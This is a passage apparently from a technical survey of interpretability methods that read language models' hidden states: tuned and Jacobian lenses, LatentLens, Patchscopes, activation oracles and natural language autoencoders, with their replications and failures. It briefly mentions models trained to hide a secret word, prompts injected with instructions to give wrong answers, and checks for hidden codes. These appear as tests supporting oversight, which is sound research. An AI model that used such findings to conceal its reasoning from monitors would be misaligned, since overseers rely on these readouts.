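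A good predictor could still rely on features that the model ignores, so the tuned lens paper also reports two causal tests. In the first, the researchers searched for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Layer 18 is three-quarters of the way through that 24-layer model, so this result is only weak evidence about early layers. The second test checked whether the two predictions also changed in the same way, for example by both making "dog" more likely. They agreed more often at later layers, and somewhat more often for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

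Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to detect altered prompts. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer, and tried to identify those prompts from how the probability of each answer changed across layers. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector that only measured how unusual the middle-layer hidden state was did at least as well on all but one task, so translating the states into token probabilities added little.

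Later comparisons gave mixed results:

- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the layer at which adding a direction to the hidden state would best change the output of Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens found the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five types of task. The tuned lens did so for one.
- *LatentLens* (2026) tested four language models that take image data as input. For the image positions, the tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of the readings interpretable in one model and did worse than the logit lens in the other three.
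- Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one dictionary of features on every layer of a model. Many features were active at only one layer for a given token. If drift were the reason, translating all layers into shared coordinates first should have made the same features appear at more layers. Using the tuned lens's translators for this did not clearly help.

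The result from Lawson and colleagues is the most relevant to drift, but it doesn't rule out a shared set of features. Training a translator to predict the next token doesn't push it to align features that don't affect that token. The steering result has a similar explanation. The added direction acts through the model's own layers and unembedding, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* argues that the logit lens measures this effect more directly than a lens with a learned correction.

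### What the tuned lens learned in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* casts doubt on the tuned lens's success in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues examined the trained translators for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over the first 33% of depth, the tuned lens and the logit lens assigned similar directions to the same token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but gave very different readings. Removing the tuned lens's bias term almost eliminated the difference between the readings.

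The matrix A was thus effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias term b alone. This term is the same for every input, so it can't extract anything new from the hidden state. It can still lower perplexity by bringing the lens's average prediction closer to the model's, for instance by raising the probability of common words everywhere. In the toy example, a reader who can't tell the states apart can still do better by always guessing the more common animal.

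Low perplexity and low bias are therefore poor evidence that the tuned lens has decoded anything from early layers. A fairer test would compare it with a lens that has only a bias term, or with a fixed list of token frequencies. Belrose and colleagues considered a bias-only lens as a step towards their final formula, but they mainly compared the tuned lens with the logit lens.

In the middle of the network, the tuned lens has the opposite fault and predicts the output too well. On the Mars prompt, it returned the final answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the network onward, skipping the intermediate steps, although "Mars" appeared further down the list at some layers. On a protein sequence it returned the next letter, and on a line of poetry it returned whitespace.

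This happens because the lens is trained to match the model's output, which rewards an early guess at "red" over a correct reading of "Mars". The problem is worst where the next token is trivial. On two sets of prompts, one read at a full stop and the other at a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts the model needed for its later steps.

### What remains of the drift explanation in early layers

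If early layers already held the model's guess at the next token in rotated form, training should have found the rotation, just as it would find the quarter turn for cat and dog. The matrices learned for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close to the identity, which is evidence against that version of the drift explanation. The model does have an offset, but correcting it did not reveal any words.

There are two reasons not to conclude more. First, if the Sonnet translators were trained with the usual recipe, they started at the identity and were penalized for moving away from it, so a weak training signal might have left them there even if a somewhat better map existed. Second, the objective rewards only information that helps predict the next token. An early layer might hold "fourth planet" along a rotated direction that barely affects the next word at that position, and training would not teach the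 tuned lens to find it.

Part of the difficulty may be beyond any change of coordinates. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, considered the function f that takes a hidden state to the average of the final states at the same and later positions. They then took the affine map that best approximates f and defined the error that remains:

error = E ‖f(h) − (A\*h + b\*)‖²

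E is the average over hidden states, and A\* and b\* are the best possible matrix and bias. If later layers only rotated, stretched and shifted the state, this error would be zero. It is above zero if, for example, the hidden state is a single number, equally likely to be positive or negative, and later layers compute its absolute value. The best straight-line fit is flat, so an affine reader can do no better than output a constant, even though the state determines the answer exactly.

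Yan and colleagues report that in Qwen3-8B this error shrinks towards the output. More nonlinear steps follow an early state than a late one, so a single map is a worse substitute for the rest of the network at early layers. But the error concerns what the state will become, so a simple probe could still find a property that the state holds now.

### What each layer does to a small change

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured more directly what individual layers do to directions. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state entering the layer changes the state leaving it. In the toy example, a layer that turned cat from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and dog from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) would have that quarter turn as its Jacobian. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text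 samples.

For each layer, they compared the 64 input directions that the layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions where the amplified changes appear. A score of 1 means that the two sets span the same space, as they do for a symmetric matrix. In Llama, unrelated sets would score about 0.016, and the measured score rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29 of 32. So early layers move what they amplify into quite different directions, while late layers mostly keep it in place. The other two models showed similar patterns.

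Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers near-pure rotators, although a pure rotation preserves all lengths and Llama's first few layers stretch some directions about a million times more than others. Late layers look symmetric mainly because they change little, so most of their Jacobian comes from the carried-forward h(l) term. With that term removed, the symmetry score stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

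Training produces much of this pattern. In OLMo before training, the average score was 0.64 for early layers, 0.95 for middle layers and 0.98 for late layers. After training, the averages were 0.43, 0.65 and 0.86. The higher scores in late layers are consistent with the fact that the logit lens has worked best near the output.

Early layers rotate directions strongly, yet the tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not learn a rotation to undo this. The two findings come from different models, but another measurement by Fernando and Guitchounts suggests a reason. They multiplied the Jacobians together to find how a small change at the first layer affects the final state. In Llama, nearly all of the effect passed through about seven of 4,096 directions, as measured by effective rank. For a change made just before the last layer, the effective rank was about 436. In OLMo, the effective rank for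 the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it.

Most directions in an early state therefore have very little direct, linear influence on the output. A lens trained to match the output gets almost no signal about them, whether or not they have rotated. These directions may still matter to the model, because the calculation ran each layer on a single token in isolation and so excludes anything that attention carries to other positions. The calculation also describes only very small changes, and replacing "fourth" with "fifth" in a prompt is not a small change.

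In the middle of the network, the Jacobian lens, another linear correction, recovers words that the logit lens misses. Basis mismatch therefore accounts for part of the logit lens's failure there. Features probably rotate even more in the first third of the network, but no one has yet found a linear map into the vocabulary that makes those layers readable in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

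## The Jacobian lens and the first layers it can read

The Jacobian lens estimates what the later layers would do to a hidden state, whereas the logit lens ignores those layers. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026. They calculate how small changes to a hidden state would affect the model's final states, then average the results over many texts. They use this average to translate one layer's coordinates into those of the output, without training the lens to predict anything.

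### How the lens works

Take the hidden state at layer l and token position t, and change it slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at the same position. Attention can also carry it to later positions and alter the final states there. If the change δ is small enough, its effect on the final state at position t′ is almost exactly linear:

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)] · δ

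The term in brackets is a d × d Jacobian matrix, like the single-layer ones in the previous section, but it covers every layer from l to the end. The entry in row i and column j is how much entry i of the final state changes per unit change in entry j of the earlier state.

This matrix differs from text to text and from position to position. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training data:

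J(l) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

The result is one fixed matrix for each layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final step:

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each row of W · J(l) gives one token's *lens direction*, the direction at layer l that, on average, most raises the token's score at the output. J(l) is derived from tiny changes to the hidden state, but the lens applies it to the whole hidden state, so the lens is accurate only to the extent that the later layers behave linearly.

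The average includes later positions because models often retrieve facts before using them. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next token would probably not show it. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote the review at Anthropic's request, points out that versions of the lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

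The lens averages the Jacobian over texts to capture what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it leads to in one context. Suppose the final state of a toy model has three entries, which are the scores for "Mars", "red" and "Phobos" (a moon of Mars), and that direction m at layer 10 stands for Mars. In two of four prompts the model goes on to name the planet, so adding one unit of m changes the final state by (1, 0, 0). The third prompt is a question about the planet's colour, and the same addition gives (0, 1, 0). The fourth is a question about a moon, and it gives (0, 0, 1). The Jacobian of the colour prompt alone would translate m as "red". The average change is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the lens translates m as "Mars" on every prompt, including the one about colour. The average could favour another word if the model rarely named the planet.

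Computing J takes one backward pass through the network for each prompt and each entry of the final state. If the final state has 4,096 entries, 1,000 prompts require about 4 million passes, which researchers can run in batches and need to run only once. Far fewer prompts are often enough. A lens computed from ten prompts beat both older lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's group computed a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs, and it seemed to work reasonably well.

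Gurnee and colleagues also tried several variants, such as holding the attention weights fixed, and got broadly similar results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

### Causal effect and prediction

Training rewards the tuned lens for predicting "red" while the model is still processing Mars. The Jacobian instead describes how the output would change if the Mars component were slightly stronger and everything else in the prompt stayed the same. Nanda argues that such a small change doesn't trigger the further processing that a full-strength concept would, so the result reflects what the state holds now.

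This can't be the whole explanation, because in a prompt where the model is already converting Mars to its colour, even a tiny change would pass through that conversion, as it does in the toy example. Averaging over prompts has to remove the remaining effect of such conversions.

In theory, the two approaches can give the same matrix. Yan and colleagues show that the average Jacobian would equal the matrix that best predicts the target by least squares if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and fully determined the target. Suppose the later layers cube a single number, so that f(h) = h³. If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope of f and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is always either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

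Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues do allow for this with a separate error term, which in Qwen3-8B gets smaller in layers closer to the output. The final state also depends on the rest of the text, and the tuned lens is trained only on the next token. The two lenses therefore differ for several reasons, and no one has measured how much each reason contributes.

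Ostrow and colleagues offer another account of what the lens picks up. For a direction v of unit length, they split the size of its average effect into three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is how far a change along v typically moves the final states. The other two, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is high if it points the same way in different texts. Suppose a change along v moves the final state by 2 units one way in half of all texts and by 2 units the opposite way in the other half. Then a is 2 but ρ_c is 0, so the lens misses v completely, however much the model relies on it.

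Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden variables, varying one factor at a time. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every training run. If the theory also holds for large models, the lens should favour stable content, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech. They propose variants tuned to faster-changing content, but have tried them only on these toy models.

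### Recovering intermediate concepts

The Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses at finding known intermediate concepts in six sets of prompts, which cover two-step facts, associations, other languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues chose one position to read and counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They then plotted the share of recovered concepts against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

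The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens modestly on two-step facts and associations and substantially on the other four sets. A hit at any layer counts, so the score reflects how well each lens does at its best depth. Nanda suspects that many of the concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the score may understate how much the Jacobian lens helps in earlier layers.

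Two further tests measured whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds:

- **Ablation.** The researchers removed the hidden state's component along the concept's lens direction and measured how far the output probabilities moved. On two-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction had about twice the effect of removing the logit or tuned lens's direction.
- **Swaps.** They exchanged the amounts of two concepts in the hidden state and left everything else alone. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 and 5. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer to the matching one substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

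On the 50 two-step prompts from the first section, these swaps succeeded in 54% of trials for Haiku, compared with 70% for both Sonnet and Opus. But the "spider" direction might already contain some "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. If so, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet, the concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests the model uses "spider" before it has computed "eight".

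The Jacobian lens ranked last at next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed or changed the steps leading to it. This is a reasonable trade for oversight, since an overseer can already see the output. But it means researchers can't check the lens by how well it predicts the next token, which would be easy because they could use any text. They have to test for intermediate concepts instead, using prompts for which someone already knows what the model must be computing.

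The Jacobian lens's directions have the larger effect in some tests but not others. *MicroLens* (2026) tried to make a model say a chosen word by adding the word's direction to the hidden state at the last token. The logit lens's direction succeeded for at least 90% of items starting at layers 6 to 8, depending on the task, while the Jacobian lens's direction reached that rate only starting at layers 22 to 30. The Jacobian lens's direction worked better for swapping facts. The logit lens's direction is the one the unembedding reads, and the residual stream carries it to the output almost unchanged, so forcing a word into the output is weak evidence of how the middle layers represent the concept.

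### Replications on open models

Groups outside Anthropic have had mixed success with the lens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested the lens's directions on 19 models from five families, ranging from 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction at 53% of depth made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words tried. In the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for only 52% of words at that depth, but for 98.7% at 73% of depth.

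These additions worked better than those in *MicroLens*, possibly because they covered every position from the 16th onward rather than only the last token. They confirm that the directions push models towards the expected words, which is close to what the derivation guarantees, but they don't show that a readout identifies the concepts a model is using.

Nanda tested this more directly with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, using new test sets and a lens built from 25 prompts. They reproduced the results for other languages and misspelt words. Scores for associations looked poor, but Nanda counts this test as a success because it accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks this could be because the group made errors or because the model was less capable.

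The result for two-step facts was ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy and using pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The experiment didn't reproduce the evidence from Claude that the concept swap works by changing an earlier step.

Yan and colleagues found that the standard average includes a lot of noise. They built a lens for Qwen3-8B from 200 texts and measured how strongly each position affects each later one. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the effect. They rebuilt the lens from the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the concept reached the top ten. The average count across versions of the six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but the count for two-step facts did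 not improve.

Anyone can try the lens on open models at Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools. The site's example is the spider question on a Qwen model.

### The failure on GPT-2

The blog post *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports the clearest negative result. It uses 60 prompts to compare how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens rank the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it did better at one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. This test alone is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, since the lens also does worse than the logit lens on next-token prediction in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

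The second test is harder to dismiss because it measured something that a lens that averages over later positions should do well, which is to give high probability to the tokens one to five positions ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, giving the correct token several thousand times less probability. In GPT-2 medium, the deficit was 5.0 nats at one position ahead and 7.3 at five. On this measure, the deficit was smaller in the larger model but varied more with distance, although the post says that the gap widened with model size.

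A simple programming error seems unlikely, because setting J to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly and the computed Jacobians matched the measured effects of small changes. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did far better. Extreme values at the start of a text may be distorting the average in GPT-2. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens did not help meaningfully.

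Some of the logit lens's success in early layers came from favouring common words. Removing a bias towards frequent tokens that both lenses share worsened the logit lens's typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, so the logit lens still did better.

Neither test looked for unspoken intermediate concepts, which the Jacobian lens is mainly meant to find. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so it is hard to beat there. Even so, the future-token result is evidence against assuming that the Jacobian lens is better for every model. Small size may not be the only reason for the failure, because adding lens directions successfully steered models with as few as 410 million parameters, only slightly more than GPT-2 medium's 355 million. But steering a model is a different task from reading it, and no one appears to have run the six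 concept tests on GPT-2.

### Three ranges of depth

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returns different words at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and applied the lens to the hidden state in the middle of "crookedly". At intermediate layers the lens returned words such as "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers it returned "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

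Several statistics computed over many texts mark the same changes:

- **Next-token accuracy**, the share of positions at which the lens's top tokens include the model's prediction, is near zero in most early layers. It rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers.
- **Excess kurtosis** measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. It is about zero when the scores form a bell curve, as random noise would. It stays near zero for the first third of the network, then rises, and falls again near the output.
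- **Persistence** measures how often the top token at one position is also the top token at nearby positions. It is close to chance in early layers, peaks in the middle, and falls back towards chance at the end.
- **Dimensionality** measures how many independent directions the tokens' lens directions span. In early layers they crowd into a small part of the available space. They spread across most of it at the start of the middle range and spread a little further in the last layers.
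- **The number of active lens directions** is the number needed to reconstruct the hidden state before adding another helps no more than a random direction would. It rises from near zero in the first third to a median of about 25 in the middle.

The researchers use these changes to define the workspace band, the layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, where the lens finds persistent abstract content. They call the layers after this band motor layers because their content is tied to the token the model is about to produce. The 25 active directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas, since several related words can represent one concept.

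The percentages give only approximate boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues chose the upper boundary by inspecting the statistics and say that they have no principled definition of where the workspace ends. Predictions of the next token also sometimes appear inside the band. When they compared the arrangement of the lens directions between layers, they found three blocks of layers in Sonnet. The transitions between blocks are more gradual in some other models, and sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper. Nanda's group found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen 3.6 27B. An overseer would have to measure the readable range separately for each model.

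Training may also change the range. Gurnee and colleagues found a working J-space (their name for the states that can be built from a few lens directions) in a model that had only been pretrained, but they don't know when it first appears. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides data from 24 stages of one open model's training, which could help answer this.

### An empty region or a blind lens

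The statistics all depend on the Jacobian lens, so they can't explain why the first third looks empty. Gurnee and colleagues leave two possibilities open. The early layers may hold no content that the model could put into words and that a linear method could read, or they may hold such content in a form that the lens misses. The lower boundary seems to reflect a change in the model itself, because an experiment with ambiguous inputs that did not rely on the lens also found a change at around 38%.

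The lens misses some information in the early layers. At the bottom of the network, the hidden state is little more than the word the model has just read. If that word is the name of a country, the hidden state must contain it, yet the lens doesn't rank the country highly until some layers later, still before 38% depth. The early range therefore contains some information, and the lens can read part of it. This has little direct value for oversight, though, because the word is already in the prompt.

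The low dimensionality of the early lens directions is more informative. If the directions for all the tokens in the vocabulary crowd into a small space, the lens can't tell many concepts apart, whatever the hidden state contains. There are two ways this could happen:

- Changes along most early directions may have little direct effect on the final state, as Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1 8B when they left out attention between positions.
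- The changes may have large effects that differ between texts and cancel in the average. In that case the averaging would hide content that the model uses.

Ostrow and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility. In four open models, they found that the singular values of the average Jacobian, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, were quite different from those of the Jacobians for individual texts. They made this comparison halfway through the network, so it shows that averaging can distort the result, but not how much it does so in the first third. Repeating the comparison at 10% or 20% of depth would be a useful test.

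A lens built from a linear approximation should also do worst in early layers, where Yan and colleagues found the largest errors, even if the content is present. But unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no training target that could cause it to fail. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* points out that when the lens fails to carry a state to the output, the failure can therefore reveal something about the model's architecture.

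Other content is probably absent from the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" and tracked the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer, 49. None of them appeared in the first third of the network. At around 71% of depth they separated in the order of the calculation, with 21 reaching the top of the readout first, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 in the last layers. Interventions on the hidden states showed that the values mattered at the same depths. Even a perfect reading method would presumably not find 42 at 20% of depth, because the model had not yet computed it.

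The harder cases lie between a word copied from the prompt and the result of a long calculation. For example, an early layer might already have combined "fourth" and "planet" into one description without having identified Mars. The lens could miss that description because the model rarely says it, because its effect varies between texts, or because no single token names it. Testing for it requires a method that can read an early layer without translating it into the model's output vocabulary.

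## Reading a layer without the output vocabulary

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all score a hidden state against the tokens that the model can output. An early state may be more similar to other vectors, such as the input embeddings or the model's own hidden states from other texts. Nearest-neighbour methods search these vectors for the closest matches. Language decoders instead pass the hidden state to a second language model, which describes it in free text without a list of candidates. If these methods find content in layers where the lenses return noise, then the lenses fail there partly because they compare the state with output tokens.

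### Comparison with input embeddings

The simplest alternative replaces the unembedding with the embedding table. The readout computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and every row, then returns the tokens whose rows are most similar. The first layer takes these rows as input, so they should suit early layers better than the unembedding directions do.

On ordinary text, an overseer learns little about the earliest layers from this method. Before the first layer, the closest row is normally the one for the word the model has just read. Researchers have found the method more useful on images. In a vision-language model, a separate network called a vision encoder turns an image into one vector per patch, and a small projection network converts these into vectors the size of a token embedding. The language model then processes these *image tokens* alongside the text.

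In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried the method on photographs with labelled objects. They checked whether an object's label appeared among the five tokens closest to an image token. In several vision-language models, the method recovered more labels from the early and middle layers than the logit lens did, so those layers held information about objects that the logit lens missed.

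However, a nearest-neighbour search always returns a closest match, even when no match is meaningful. About 40% of the image tokens carried no information specific to the image, and deleting them did not hurt the models' performance. One group of them was almost identical from photograph to photograph, and the closest token to it was "igh". An analyst can catch such cases by checking whether the reading changes when the image does.

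### LatentLens

*LatentLens* compares hidden states with words in context. It runs about 3 million image captions through a language model and stores hidden states from eight of the model's layers. To read an image token, it finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns the captions that produced them. For a patch showing a building, it returned the word "stories" from "building with many stories". The caption makes clear that "stories" means floors, which a vocabulary token alone could not do.

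The developers built nine models by connecting each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) to each of three vision encoders, and also tested six existing vision-language models. GPT-5 judged an image token interpretable if at least one of its five closest words matched the patch, was conceptually related to it or named something elsewhere in the image. These judgements agreed substantially with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

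| Reference | Early layers, nine models | Later layers, nine models | Average, all 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vocabulary (logit lens) | Below 25% | Much higher in six models, reaching 60–80% with OLMo | 24% |
| Input embeddings | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, below 20% with Qwen2 | Similar ranges | 32% |
| Words in context (LatentLens) | Mostly 60–85% | Mostly 60–85%, falling to about 53% at the last layer with some OLMo models | 68% |

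LatentLens worked about equally well at every depth, while the logit lens worked better closer to the output. Results for the existing models varied more, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for two larger models. The size of the caption collection mattered little, as three of the models averaged 67% with 1% of the stored states and 72% with the full set.

Some of the gap may come from the form of the readings, because the judge's rule is generous and LatentLens returns whole words where the logit lens often returns fragments. The two methods also measure different things. Given a picture of the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a prediction of the next word.

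### How far the image results carry over to text

These experiments show that a lens can miss content because it compares the state with the wrong vectors, but not that early layers are just as readable for text.

An image token reaches the first layer after a vision encoder has processed the image. A text token starts as a single word, and the language model has to work out everything else. LatentLens's results suggest that, because of this difference, an image token at layer 1 isn't an early state in the way a text token is. Image tokens at the input most resembled text states from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, and then changed very little from layer to layer.

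The scoring also differs from what an overseer of text would need. LatentLens succeeds if it names what is in the input image. The equivalent for text would be returning the word the model has just read. LatentLens also did not test whether the content it found affects the model's behaviour.

Even so, the method suits the unresolved case from the previous section, in which an early layer has combined "fourth" and "planet" but not yet identified Mars. The nearest neighbours of the state at "planet" would probably be the same word in other sentences. The layer would have combined the two words if those sentences mostly described fourth planets, but probably not if they described planets in general. LatentLens's main experiments cover only image tokens, so they don't test this.

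### Moving a state into another prompt

A model's later layers already process its hidden states, so the model itself can be used to decode them. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. The method runs the model on a source prompt and copies the hidden state at one layer and position. It then runs the model on a second prompt, replaces the hidden state at a placeholder with the copy, and lets the model continue the text. One version of the second prompt shows several tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and ends with the placeholder. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the copied state represents.

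In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this prompt predicted the next token better than the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens at every layer from layer 10 upward. Layer 10 is about 25% to 36% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Below layer 10, the prompt had no consistent advantage.

Another prompt asks the model to describe an entity. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed with depth from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. They interpret this as the model gradually working out which entity the phrase names. But the early readings may come from the decoder, which could supply a familiar phrase containing "Great" even if the state held only that word. The researchers acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information, although nothing more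 can enter from the source prompt.

### Trained question-answerers

A copied state may look unlike anything the model normally receives at that point. Barez and colleagues explain that LatentQA, a method from 2024, addresses this by training the decoder. Its developers used a commercial language model to write prompts that give the target model a trait, such as talking like a pirate, along with questions and answers about that trait. They ran the prompts through the target model, saved its hidden states and fine-tuned the decoder to answer the questions from them.

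Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much broader mix of about a million examples. The LatentQA data made up 64,000 of these. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, and 600,000 asked the decoder to predict the words before or after the position it was reading. The resulting *activation oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each hidden state and a question. Near the start of the oracle's own stack, the software adds the hidden state v to the placeholder's state p:

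p′ = p + ‖p‖ · v / ‖v‖

If p has length 10 and v has length 400, the formula adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of v. Hidden states from different layers can have very different lengths, and this rescaling puts them all on the same scale.

Other researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But it often guesses, because its training does not teach it to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy in the paper is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree.

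If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the hidden state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in a hidden state and the oracle's ability to express it in an answer, and reports blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

### Natural language autoencoders

Question-answerers need training data for which someone already knows what the hidden states should contain. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026 and have used in audits, avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modules, both of which start as copies of the model they explain. The *activation verbalizer* (AV) takes a hidden state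 in place of a token embedding and writes a short explanation, z. The *activation reconstructor* (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one being explained, takes the explanation and predicts the original state. Training minimises the average squared error between the two:

L = E ‖h(l) − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always predicting the average state. Suppose the states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15. The explanations then account for 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variance.

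Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to predict the states from the lists. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions while the reconstructor keeps learning, which raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

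The reconstruction objective does not require the explanations to be readable or true. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The first stage and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model help keep the explanations in ordinary English. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, which suggests the modules had not developed a hidden code.

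An explanation can score well without describing the model's reasoning, because the recent text alone can be enough for most of the reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for an autoencoder that had read the hidden states at the same 12 positions.

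### Recovered text or the model's own content

A decoder that answers "Mars" on the fourth-planet prompt may have read Mars from the hidden state, or it may have recovered the prompt's words and worked out the answer itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this problem, called text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier successes needed hidden states. They used six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Their baseline was a language model given only the original text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the LatentQA decoder both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

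They then trained a separate Llama model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states at all positions. An ordinary language model that saw only this reconstruction also averaged about 64%. These results don't prove that LatentQA works by recovering the input text, but its scores can't rule that out.

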